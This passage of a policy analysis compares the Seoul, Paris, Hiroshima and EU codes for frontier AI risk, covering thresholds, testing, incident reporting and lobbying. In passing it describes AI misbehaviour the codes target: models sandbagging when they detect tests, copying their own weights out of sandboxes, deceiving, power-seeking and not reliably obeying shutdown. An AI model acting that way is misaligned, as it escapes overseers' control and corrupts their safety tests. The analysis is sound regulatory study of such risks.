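Fifteen of the twenty Seoul companies are therefore missing from the Paris Call, including Google, Meta and every Chinese and Emirati signatory. The newcomers do not make up for these absences, because Black Forest Labs is best known for image generators and Synthesia for video avatars, and it isn't clear that the promises for "developers of frontier models" apply to either.

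Macron wrote after the meeting that he had obtained commitments from everyone on the three priorities, but neither China nor the United States, whose Treasury Secretary took part, signed the text. The French presidency described the declaration as the first to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color. The company commitments made at Seoul in 2024 arguably came first, but the Paris declaration is new in that governments and companies both signed it and made promises in it.

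### What changed between Seoul and Paris

The Paris Call contains no thresholds, whether shared or set by each company. Signatories could add some to the common framework later, which would revive the plan ministers made at Seoul. Until then, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI still have their Seoul promise to set thresholds, but the five newcomers have made no such promise under either text.

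The promise to stop has also changed. In the grid example, a company that signed the Seoul commitments must abandon its model if it can't bring the risk below the threshold. A company that has signed only the Paris Call must be able to shut the model down, and must disclose the danger if it knows about it, but the declaration doesn't specify when it has to shut the model down. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says the companies committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong, but they promised only to be able to do so.

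The Paris wording makes one important improvement on Seoul by explicitly covering models in training and internal use. The Seoul procedure works best for dangers that testers can find and measure before release. It helps less when a model begins to act against instructions inside the company's own network and the urgent question is whether anyone can switch it off. The two promises fit together fairly well for a company that has signed both, because Seoul gives it a reason to stop and Paris provides the means to do so.

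The Paris Call goes slightly further than the Seoul commitments on outside testing. The Seoul companies agreed to consider results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate", and to explain what part outsiders play, if any. At Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluation, but with several qualifications. The joint promise to comply with national standards includes independent evaluation as a normal part of compliance, without these qualifications. A national authority that wanted outside tests could quote that promise to a reluctant signatory.

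The Paris declaration gives governments a larger role and adds provisions on whistleblowers, liability and incident reporting, which the numbered Seoul commitments do not cover. But most of the Seoul companies did not sign it, and it omits the clearest promise in the Seoul text. On balance, the changes look like a step backward in addressing the risk that a company knowingly releases a dangerous model, but they look more useful against the risk that a model causes harm before anyone has decided to release it.

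The Paris Call also has no deadlines. It refers to the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" but gives no date for the common framework, the repository or the whistleblower channels. The Seoul companies had nine months to publish their frameworks, so anyone could see which companies were late.

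## How does the EU code of practice define and manage systemic risk?

Unlike the Hiroshima, Seoul and Paris texts, the EU code rests on a legal definition of systemic risk. The ten commitments in its safety and security chapter form a single process in which a company writes a plan, tests its model, decides whether the risk is acceptable and reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The code sets many deadlines, the shortest of which is two days.

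### The legal definition

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) breaks the definition into three conditions, all of which a risk must meet. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

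The definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This leaves out faults that small models share, such as inventing court cases. Read literally, the definition also stops covering a danger as it becomes common. If small models can do in 2028 what only the largest could do in 2026, the danger is no longer specific to the most advanced models. Seemingly to handle such problems, the code has signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

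The definition has to cover harms such as pandemics, but it refers to the EU market because the EU based the AI Act mainly on its power to regulate its internal market. The harm therefore needs some connection to that market. A model with few users can still qualify if the possible harm is grave enough. A blackout in South America might not count by itself, although a model that could cause one there could presumably cause one in Europe too.

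The value chain runs from the company that trains a model, through the businesses that build products on it, to the people who use those products. The condition about scale describes how a weakness in one model can reappear in thousands of products.

None of the three conditions mentions deaths or permanent damage. Samwald and colleagues list features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, including speed, chain reactions, harm that is hard to reverse, and the ability of a few people to cause disproportionate damage. But these are only "contributing" characteristics, so a risk can be systemic without any of them. The EU term therefore covers more than catastrophe.

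### The compute presumption

The AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations of training computation, which stands in for a model's capabilities because those can't be measured before the model exists.

Engineers estimate a model's training computation by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Training needs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the sum is:

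6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations

This is three times the threshold. With the same data, a model of about 167 billion parameters would land almost exactly on it.

CSET named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models above the threshold. All of them are now far behind the frontier, so the category covers more than the newest and most dangerous models. The threshold can also miss dangerous models, because better training methods produce the same abilities with less computation, and because a model can gain ability by reasoning for longer during use, which is not counted in the training computation. To allow for both kinds of error, the AI Act lets a company argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and lets the Commission designate a model that is below it.

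### What companies must look for

Under Appendix 1 of the chapter, signatories should draw up a list of risks by considering five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples include major accidents, failures of critical infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health and concentration of power.

Developers also have to consider where a risk might come from. One source is a model's capabilities, such as long-term planning or automating AI research. Another is its propensities, or what it tends to do, such as deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals or colluding with other models. The rest are its affordances, or what its setting allows it to do, and other features of its surroundings, including its access to tools, the number of its users and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

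A model that can write malware but reliably refuses has the capability without the propensity. A model with modest skills that tends to delete files without asking might raise no concern in any capability test and still do a lot of damage once connected to a company's servers.

Whatever else a company finds, it must always assess four "specified" risks. Early drafts had a longer compulsory list.

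The EU code's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk covers accidents as well as attacks. It includes making CBRN weapons significantly easier for malicious actors to develop or use, and making an attack significantly worse. The G7's Hiroshima code refers only to lower barriers to entry, so the EU wording more clearly covers help for a trained biologist who could already make a pathogen and wants a deadlier one. Neither code sets a numerical threshold for how much help is too much.

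The code defines loss of control by whether people can "reliably" direct, modify or shut down a model, so a model that failed to respond to one shutdown command in fifty would arguably meet the definition before it had harmed anyone. The code also lists possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and models improving themselves or other AI systems. This fills most of the gaps in the Hiroshima list.

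Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. The code also lists "attack scaling" among the ways a model could add to the danger, which suggests that volume matters too. A large wave of crude attacks might therefore count, although a literal reading of the definition could exclude it.

Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets may be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", so a campaign aimed at one general or central banker could qualify. The definition would exclude a model that misleads people by mistake, because the distortion must be strategic.

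Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside these four when its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. But the code allows a signatory, after considering threats to fundamental rights, to conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that type, which it does not allow for the four specified risks.

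### An example: writing the framework

A hypothetical company is about to train a model with 500 billion parameters. (Its risk tiers and test results are also invented.) Training will cross 10^25 operations about a third of the way through, but the company cannot wait until then to notify the Commission. The AI Act requires it to do so within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross that threshold.

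The first commitment is to write a safety framework. The company's management must approve it within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before the model's release. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

The framework sets out when the company will run quick tests during training, how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it will need at each level of danger. It also states whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead. The company must estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has built. None of the other codes requires such a forecast, and it could give the AI Office months of warning.

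For each specified risk, the company has to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. For cyber offence, it might write these:

| Tier (invented) | What the model can do | What the company will do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speeds up a skilled attacker's work but cannot complete a break-in | Train the model to refuse; watch for suspicious accounts |
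| 2 | Guides a novice into a replica of a company's network in at least 20 of 100 attempts | Add filters, vet customers who want security tools, protect the weights more tightly |
| 3 | Breaks into a replica of a power grid operator's network, without human help, in at least 4 of 100 attempts | Keep the model off the market |

The code contains no figure that would prevent another company from starting tier 3 at 40 successful attempts in its own table.

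### Identifying and measuring the risk

Under the second commitment, the company identifies the model's systemic risks and writes scenarios for each. These risks always include cyber offence. One scenario might describe a criminal gang with little expertise using the model to attack a regional power grid. Another might describe a single customer using thousands of copies of the model to attack hospitals on the same night.

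The third commitment is to analyse these risks. The company gathers background information, such as records of past attacks and the abilities of rival models. It tests its own model, works out the steps that could lead to each scenario, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, though two companies could easily mean different things by the same word.

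Under the code, testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, using at least the skills a real attacker would have. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly because it has detected a test. They should have suitable access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

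Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. The company can skip this only if the model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

In the example, the company's own staff find that the model gets novices into the replica of a corporate network in 8 of 100 attempts. The outside evaluators, who have better tools, succeed in 14. Tier 2 is defined as 20 successes, but the code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that fail. This company's framework treats a tier as reached at half the defining score, which is 10 successes for tier 2, so the outside evaluators' result puts the model in that tier.

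For tier 3, the margin lowers the threshold from 4 successes in 100 attempts to 2. The model fails all 100 attempts on the grid operator's replica, but if attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 3% would still do this in about one in twenty such tests (0.97^100 is about 0.05). The company therefore runs 300 attempts, and the model fails them all. A model with a true rate of 1% would do this only about once in twenty tests, so the company can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 2%. The code gives "large enough sample sizes" as one sign of a sound test but doesn't specify any sizes, so a less careful company might have stopped at 100.

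### Deciding whether to proceed

Under the fourth commitment, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it determines that each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the signatory must fix this before going ahead. It may have to restrict the model, keep it off the market or recall it. It then adds safeguards and repeats the risk identification, the analysis and the decision on whether the risks are acceptable.

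The model in the example has reached tier 2, so the company cannot release it with the safeguards it had planned for tier 1. It adds the filters and customer checks listed in its table. The fifth commitment requires safeguards to withstand people trying to defeat them, so the company hires testers to attack its filters for a month. In the second week, the testers get past the filters by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces. The company closes this gap, and the testers find no others in the time they have.

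The company now has to decide whether this is enough. Its testers found one way around the filters in a month, and the public will have years to look for others. The company might judge the remaining risk acceptable because attackers would need to be as skilled as its best testers, and people with that skill could break into most networks without the model. A regulator might disagree, but the code leaves the decision to the company and does not require it to wait for the AI Office's approval.

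### Protecting the weights

Under the sixth commitment, the company protects the model and the computers storing it from theft. The company defines a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. The code describes such an outside group as about ten experienced professionals who already have substantial tools for cyberattacks and spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

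This standard is firmer than the Hiroshima code's comparison with trade secrets. But the fixed minimum doesn't cover foreign intelligence services, which a company has to include only if it expects them to attack. A company with a frontier model ought to expect such attacks, and the code requires it to consider the model's capabilities when it sets its security goal.

The definition of an insider includes AI models as well as employees. Companies must therefore reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights elsewhere by running it in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the model can reach.

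Two exceptions concern open models. The sixth commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, and the duty to protect a model's weights ends when the company publishes them, since nobody can guard them after that. Before publishing the weights, a company must still show that the model's risk would be acceptable once they are public.

### Reporting to the AI Office

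The seventh commitment requires the company to give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. In it, the company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what could make that explanation no longer true. The report includes the test results, a description of the safeguards and their limits, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It also includes at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant test, so officials can examine them directly.

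In the example, the AI Office would learn that outsiders scored 14 while the company's staff scored 8, and how the testers bypassed the first filters. A good official would probably ask why the safety margin is half the score rather than a third.

If the AI Office believes that a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days after the model's release, when millions of people may already be using it. The company must still provide an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead with the release and any information that changes the wider picture of systemic risk.

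After that, the company updates the report whenever something seriously undermines its reasoning, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

### Who is responsible inside the company?

The eighth commitment divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs: overseeing how the company handles it, managing it day to day, monitoring that work, and independently checking that the work is adequate. The simplest way to comply is to give oversight to a board committee and monitoring to a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products. Without this separation, someone responsible for warning about a model's cyber capabilities might also have a bonus that depends on its launch.

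Companies should also promote a "healthy risk culture". One suggested sign is that a company does not retaliate against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks, if the staff have good reason to believe the information is true. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) contains a legal analysis of the whole commitment. It identifies the division of the four jobs as the part most in need of clarification and provides a checklist for dividing them.

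### When something goes wrong

After release, the company must monitor how people use the model and give enough qualified independent evaluators free access to it. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. The Paris Call contains no comparable protection for outside researchers.

The ninth commitment covers serious incidents. If a model contributes to one, directly or indirectly, the company must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed number of days:

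| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model's copying them out itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must report an incident if it has established or reasonably suspects a link to its model. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

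Three months after the release in the example, a gang uses the model to break into a grid operator's network and cuts power to a region for six hours. The company first hears of the attack on the news. Ten days later, while reviewing unusual accounts, it finds conversations that match the attack. The reporting deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so its first report can be on time even though it comes at least ten days after the attack.

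The right deadline is less obvious. A six-hour blackout is serious, but the operator restored the power, so the disruption may not be "irreversible", as the two-day deadline requires. The five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach then seems to apply. If a hospital patient died during the blackout, the deadline for reporting the death would be ten days, which is oddly longer. The company would do best to report within two days anyway, because it can note in the first report what it does not yet know.

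Official guidance does not settle these questions. The European Commission's (2025) September draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, and explicitly excludes the separate duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

Under the tenth and last commitment, the company keeps detailed records of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, and gives them to the AI Office on request. It publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The public might therefore learn that the company tested for cyber offence and found the risk acceptable, but not that the company's own testers got lower scores than outside testers did.

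### Stricter than the other codes

Signatories to the EU chapter must address all four specified risks, whereas the Seoul and Hiroshima texts let developers choose which risks to address. Signatories must also use measurable tiers, add a safety margin, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and give a regulator their reasons by the time of release. The fourth commitment retains the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks, and adds a more detailed procedure.

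CSET judged in July 2025 that the chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing and could improve safety considerably if enough companies adopted it. Its analysts particularly valued the rule that companies must define acceptable risk in advance, because this stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a launch.

The chapter does, however, allow companies to update their frameworks. The company in the example could raise the threshold for tier 2 from 20 successes to 40 after seeing its results, as long as it recorded the change, explained it and told the AI Office. An official who compared the two versions would notice the change, and it would look bad. The rule is therefore likely to discourage most companies from making late changes, but it does not prevent them.

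### What the developer still decides

The code's largest gap is that each company sets its own acceptance criteria. CSET also made this point, and added that the limited duty to publish greatly reduces outside scrutiny. Customers and researchers often cannot compare different companies' thresholds, although the AI Office can.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the problem extends beyond thresholds. A company has to justify its criteria, but it has wide discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. In her view, many decisions that look technical are value judgements, and companies don't have to present them as such.

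One of her examples is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused to do a dangerous task during tests of what it could do. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model could do the task but was unwilling. This is the cautious choice, and the company disclosed it. A company that counted refusals as failures would make its model look safer. In the cyber example, if the model refused in 10 of the 100 novice attempts and failed in another 76, it would score 14 if refusals counted as failures and 24 if they counted as successes. Only the score of 24 passes the original bar for tier 2.

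The chapter partly addresses this problem. Evaluators should have access to a version of the model with few safeguards, and enough engineering support to spot refusals that make the model seem less capable than it is. But the chapter has no rule for how companies should score the refusals that remain.

Her second example is OpenAI's decision to release the same model even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. More or better testing cannot settle how much loss of visibility is acceptable. The chapter does more here than her criticism suggests, because it lists less readable reasoning as an example of something a company should tell the AI Office about in its model report. But the company doesn't have to defend the decision as a choice between values.

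Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office leave these decisions to companies but keep a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where they cannot avoid a value judgement. Each company would explain what it chose at each point and why. This modest change to the code would make companies easier to compare. It would not help much if several of them made the same bad choice, although officials would have a record of that choice to challenge.

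Under the code's rules on "similarly safe or safer" models, a company can skip the independent tests and the public summaries if it shows that a new model is no more dangerous than a safe reference model. Any model released before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model may therefore never have gone through the ten commitments. This matters little for frontier models, because they are usually more capable than any model from 2025.

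### Guidance since 2025

The AI Office has begun to narrow some of this discretion. In July 2026 it met signatories to discuss "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies include in their frameworks. These clauses let a company relax its approach if competitors are already releasing similar and possibly unsafe models, on the theory that one more adds little danger. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office attached strict requirements for evidence and procedure but has not settled how to judge whether a competitor's model is less safe.

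These clauses fit badly with the fourth commitment, which concerns whether the risks from the company's own model are acceptable. In the cyber example, the company's tier 3 model would be just as able to attack a power grid after a rival released a tier 3 model, though keeping the company's model off the market might protect fewer people. The AI Office has accepted that this argument has some merit, but it has not explained what would count as an exceptional case.

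At the same meeting, officials described how companies could use data on real use in their risk assessments after release. The company in the example might have caught the gang earlier if it had looked for groups of accounts probing industrial control software, rather than relying only on its pre-launch tests.

The AI Office has also worked on who should do the outside testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop at which officials presented a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations broadly welcomed the system but raised some concerns. It reflects the AI Office's current views, which may change. The scoring system matters because the code requires evaluators to be free of a company's financial and managerial influence,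 but a small testing firm may earn much of its income from the few companies whose models it tests.

The next step may be to place evaluators inside the companies. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited proposals for a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluation, in which independent experts get employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators could see models that the company never releases and find out how it chose the number 20 for tier 2. The workshop's questions include how much of their findings evaluators could publish, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact them.

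## Who wrote the codes, and who shaped them?

Different people wrote each of the four codes, but AI companies influenced all of them. Much of the Hiroshima code repeats promises that American companies had already made to the White House, and the Seoul commitments are based on safety policies that a few companies had already written. Only the EU published a series of drafts, so its process shows most clearly what changed under pressure.

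| Code | Who wrote it | Who else had a say | Time taken | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | G7 and EU officials, with Japan in the chair | The OECD; a public survey lasting a week | About five months | Any G7 government |
| Seoul | British and South Korean governments, with the companies | No known public consultation | Not public | Each company, for itself |
| EU | Thirteen independent experts | About 1,000 participants | About ten months | The Commission and member states, which had to approve the text; each company, for itself |
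| Paris | The French presidency | AI executives, other governments, researchers | Under five months from the first contacts | Each state and company, for itself |

### The Hiroshima code's American source

The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process at their summit in May 2023, and officials from the seven governments and the EU negotiated the code. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed the G7 members on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and reported their answers in September. In October the European Commission gave the public only a week to comment, through an online survey, on the draft guiding principles, a shorter companion to the code.

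The officials had an American text to work from. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included a list of dangers to test for. Much of that list reappeared in the G7 code three months later, in places almost word for word:

| Danger | White House commitments, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
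|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors, for weapons development, design acquisition ..." |
| Cyberattacks | "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "enable vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" |
| Self-replication | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" |

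This explains two odd features of the Hiroshima code: the remark that dangerous cyber capabilities "might be appropriate to include in a system" and the advice to guard a model's weights like trade secrets. Both come from the White House commitments, and both are natural points for a company to make about its own products.

The G7 also broadened the list, adding nuclear weapons, interference with critical infrastructure, models that train other models, and the clause about chain reactions. Using the American text probably made agreement easier, since the US government and the main American developers had already accepted most of the wording. But it also meant that the White House and seven companies had settled much of the G7's list of catastrophic risks before others were consulted in the October survey.

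### Company frameworks and the Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments worked out the Seoul commitments directly with the companies, and neither government appears to have published a draft or a record of the talks. The commitments' main idea, thresholds that trigger safeguards or a halt, was already in use. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement at Seoul.

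Governments had influenced these policies too. Before its first AI summit, in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and its guidance recommended stronger safeguards for more capable models.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published frameworks when they signed at Seoul, so they were promising to continue existing work. Companies without a framework had to write one within nine months. The existing frameworks covered different risks and measured them differently, which may be why the Seoul text left both choices to each company. A common threshold would have forced at least some of the leading developers to rewrite policies they had only just published.

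### From Évian to the Paris Call

The Paris Call followed a working lunch between G7 leaders and AI executives in Évian on 17 June 2026. ABC Color describes the November meeting in Paris as a continuation of those contacts. Proceso Digital's *Directivos de OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic y ocho más* lists twelve companies at the lunch, and eight of them later signed the declaration: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The other four, Google, Meta, Salesforce and the Indian company Sarvam AI, did not sign. Two signatories, Microsoft and Hugging Face, were not on the lunch list. The guest list probably explains why Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Synthesia, which makes video avatars, signed a text about frontier models.

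Catastrophic risk was only part of the agenda at Évian. The French presidency emphasized protecting children online. Diplomats told Proceso Digital that the G7 also wanted to avoid barriers to innovation among its members and to stop China from dominating the market. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told the Associated Press that participants discussed several proposals for governing AI and that the consensus was "we need something".

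After the lunch, Macron announced a more definite plan. According to EFE's *El G7 trabajará para que los modelos de IA no caigan*, he said G7 ministers would work on common standards until September and then report to the leaders. He linked the plan to a US decision to block foreign users' access to some of Anthropic's models, which had led the company to withdraw two of them worldwide. Macron called Washington's first reaction "nationalist" and argued that democracies should respond to such dangers together.

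In October the United States refused to agree to a common G7 text, which needed the agreement of all seven governments. A declaration that anyone could join was a practical way around this refusal, because only its signatories had to agree to it.

Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported three days before the Paris meeting that Macron had invited researchers, practitioners and industry figures as part of an initiative called Global Tech Thinkers. About fifty people took part, in person or by video, including representatives of the United Nations and the OECD. According to ABC Color, the executives came from seven companies. Ten companies signed, so at least three seem to have done so without an executive taking part.

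The declaration refers to areas of consensus from "today's discussions", but the Élysée published it the same evening, so French officials must have prepared most of it beforehand. The governments and companies that signed had probably seen a draft. Outside researchers and the public apparently had no chance to comment.

### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The EU process was slower and much more open. In September 2024, the European Commission appointed thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The AI Office selected them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

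One group handled transparency and copyright. The other three worked on what became the safety chapter: assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and managing them within a company. Matthias Samwald, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired these three groups. Bengio also later joined the Paris meeting, and Stanciuc lists Bengio's organisation, LawZero, among the declaration's supporters.

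The European Commission reports in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) that more than 1,000 stakeholders took part in drafting the code, including developers, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. They sent 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The AI Office coordinated and documented the discussions and, the Commission says, invited public bodies from around the world to observe.

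The schedule was tight. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* dates the three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Participants had nineteen days to comment on the third. A large company could assign a team of lawyers to reviewing the drafts, but many civil society groups had one or two people following the whole process.

The AI Act called for a final text by 2 May 2025, and the experts delivered it on 10 July, ten weeks late. An AI Office official blamed requests for longer consultations, as Kroet reported in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (2025). The delay left companies about three weeks to study the code before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August.

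### Did model providers have privileged access?

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, contains the most detailed complaint about access. The groups interviewed insiders and obtained confidential lobby papers. Model providers could attend separate workshops with the chairs, and fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and insiders said those organisations never received the minutes they had been promised.

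Those organisations did take part in working group meetings and plenaries, but under strict limits. They submitted written questions in advance, and other participants voted on which ones the chairs should answer. They could speak only if they were given a slot, could not use a chat, and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. A participant from the rights group Article 19 said organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

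Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but a few dozen companies in a workshop can explain their objections in far more detail than hundreds of organisations voting on questions.

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone could contribute equally and by the same routes. This is hard to reconcile with the chairs' account, because the third draft openly lists provider workshops as a feature of the process. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence, telling the investigators that the arrangement could be a compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. The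 chairs also had good reason to ask developers whether a proposed test was feasible, because few others had run one.

Corporate Europe Observatory also criticised the Commission's choice of consultants, because all three firms supporting the AI Office had ties to model providers. One of them, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft, and another, the research centre CEPS, counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. These ties are weaker evidence of influence, because insiders said the consultants mainly organised meetings and communications and summarised written comments. A professor of public management also told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

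More serious complaints came near the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of the think tank The Future Society wrote that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a group of members of the European Parliament complained in July that Parliament had no say on significant late changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. Regnier's denial dates from April, so it does not answer either complaint.

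### Pressure for a lighter text

In early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper. In February its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, publicly called the code "unworkable and infeasible" and said Meta would not sign it in that form. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli report in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* that a Google executive objected to the provisions on copyright and third-party testing.

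In April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments, arguing against adopting the code in its current form and calling it too burdensome. It also offered to have its technology experts explain the objections. Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received the letter, and Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported that the Commission would go ahead with the code. The AI Office official who spoke to Kroet said that American companies were still "very proactive" and that their attitude had not changed under the new administration in Washington.

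Some European companies, including Mistral AI, asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The Commission declined, and Mistral signed the code.

Companies had leverage because a voluntary code without signatures would have embarrassed the Commission. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies the code would be "a joke". Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was overestimating the threat of companies refusing to sign, because it could formally adopt the code without their consent. The code would then become the official way to assess compliance with the AI Act.

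Pressure also came from people who thought the code was becoming too weak. Fortune (2025) reported in March that lawmakers who had shaped the AI Act feared the Commission was giving in to American companies and the Trump administration. In a letter on behalf of civil society participants, the 5Rights Foundation criticised the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would get worse without them, although they knew their presence helped to legitimise it.

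### What changed under pressure?

The third draft dropped the key performance indicators, which would have helped the AI Office measure whether a company was keeping each commitment. The chairs said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. They described the change as part of making the code simpler and clearer, and did not attribute it to lobbying. Reports give officials more context than indicators do, but indicators would have made companies easier to compare. The loss matters for catastrophic risk because each company also sets its own thresholds.

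The American letter cannot have caused this change, because the third draft appeared in March and the letter arrived in April. Nor can it have caused the removal of large-scale illegal discrimination from the compulsory list of risks, which Google and Microsoft had requested in identical wording. Pressure from the companies is a more plausible cause of both changes, although the only evidence for this in the case of the performance indicators is the timing.

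The final code kept a requirement for outside evaluators, despite Google's objection and wider resistance from industry. The 5Rights Foundation had complained in its letter that the third draft's commitment on external assessors covered only the systemic risks that providers had identified themselves. The final code also kept the exemption for companies that search for evaluators and fail to appoint any. The exemption is practical because few organisations can test a model for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, but a company that doesn't want outside evaluators may make little effort to find them.

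The last round cut some provisions and restored others. Members of Parliament complained in July that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals on public transparency and weaker measures on assessing and reducing risks. One of them, Brando Benifei, also said the members had secured important protections for fundamental rights and copyright. The safety part went from sixteen commitments in the third draft to ten, partly through reorganisation, so the number alone doesn't show how much the experts gave up.

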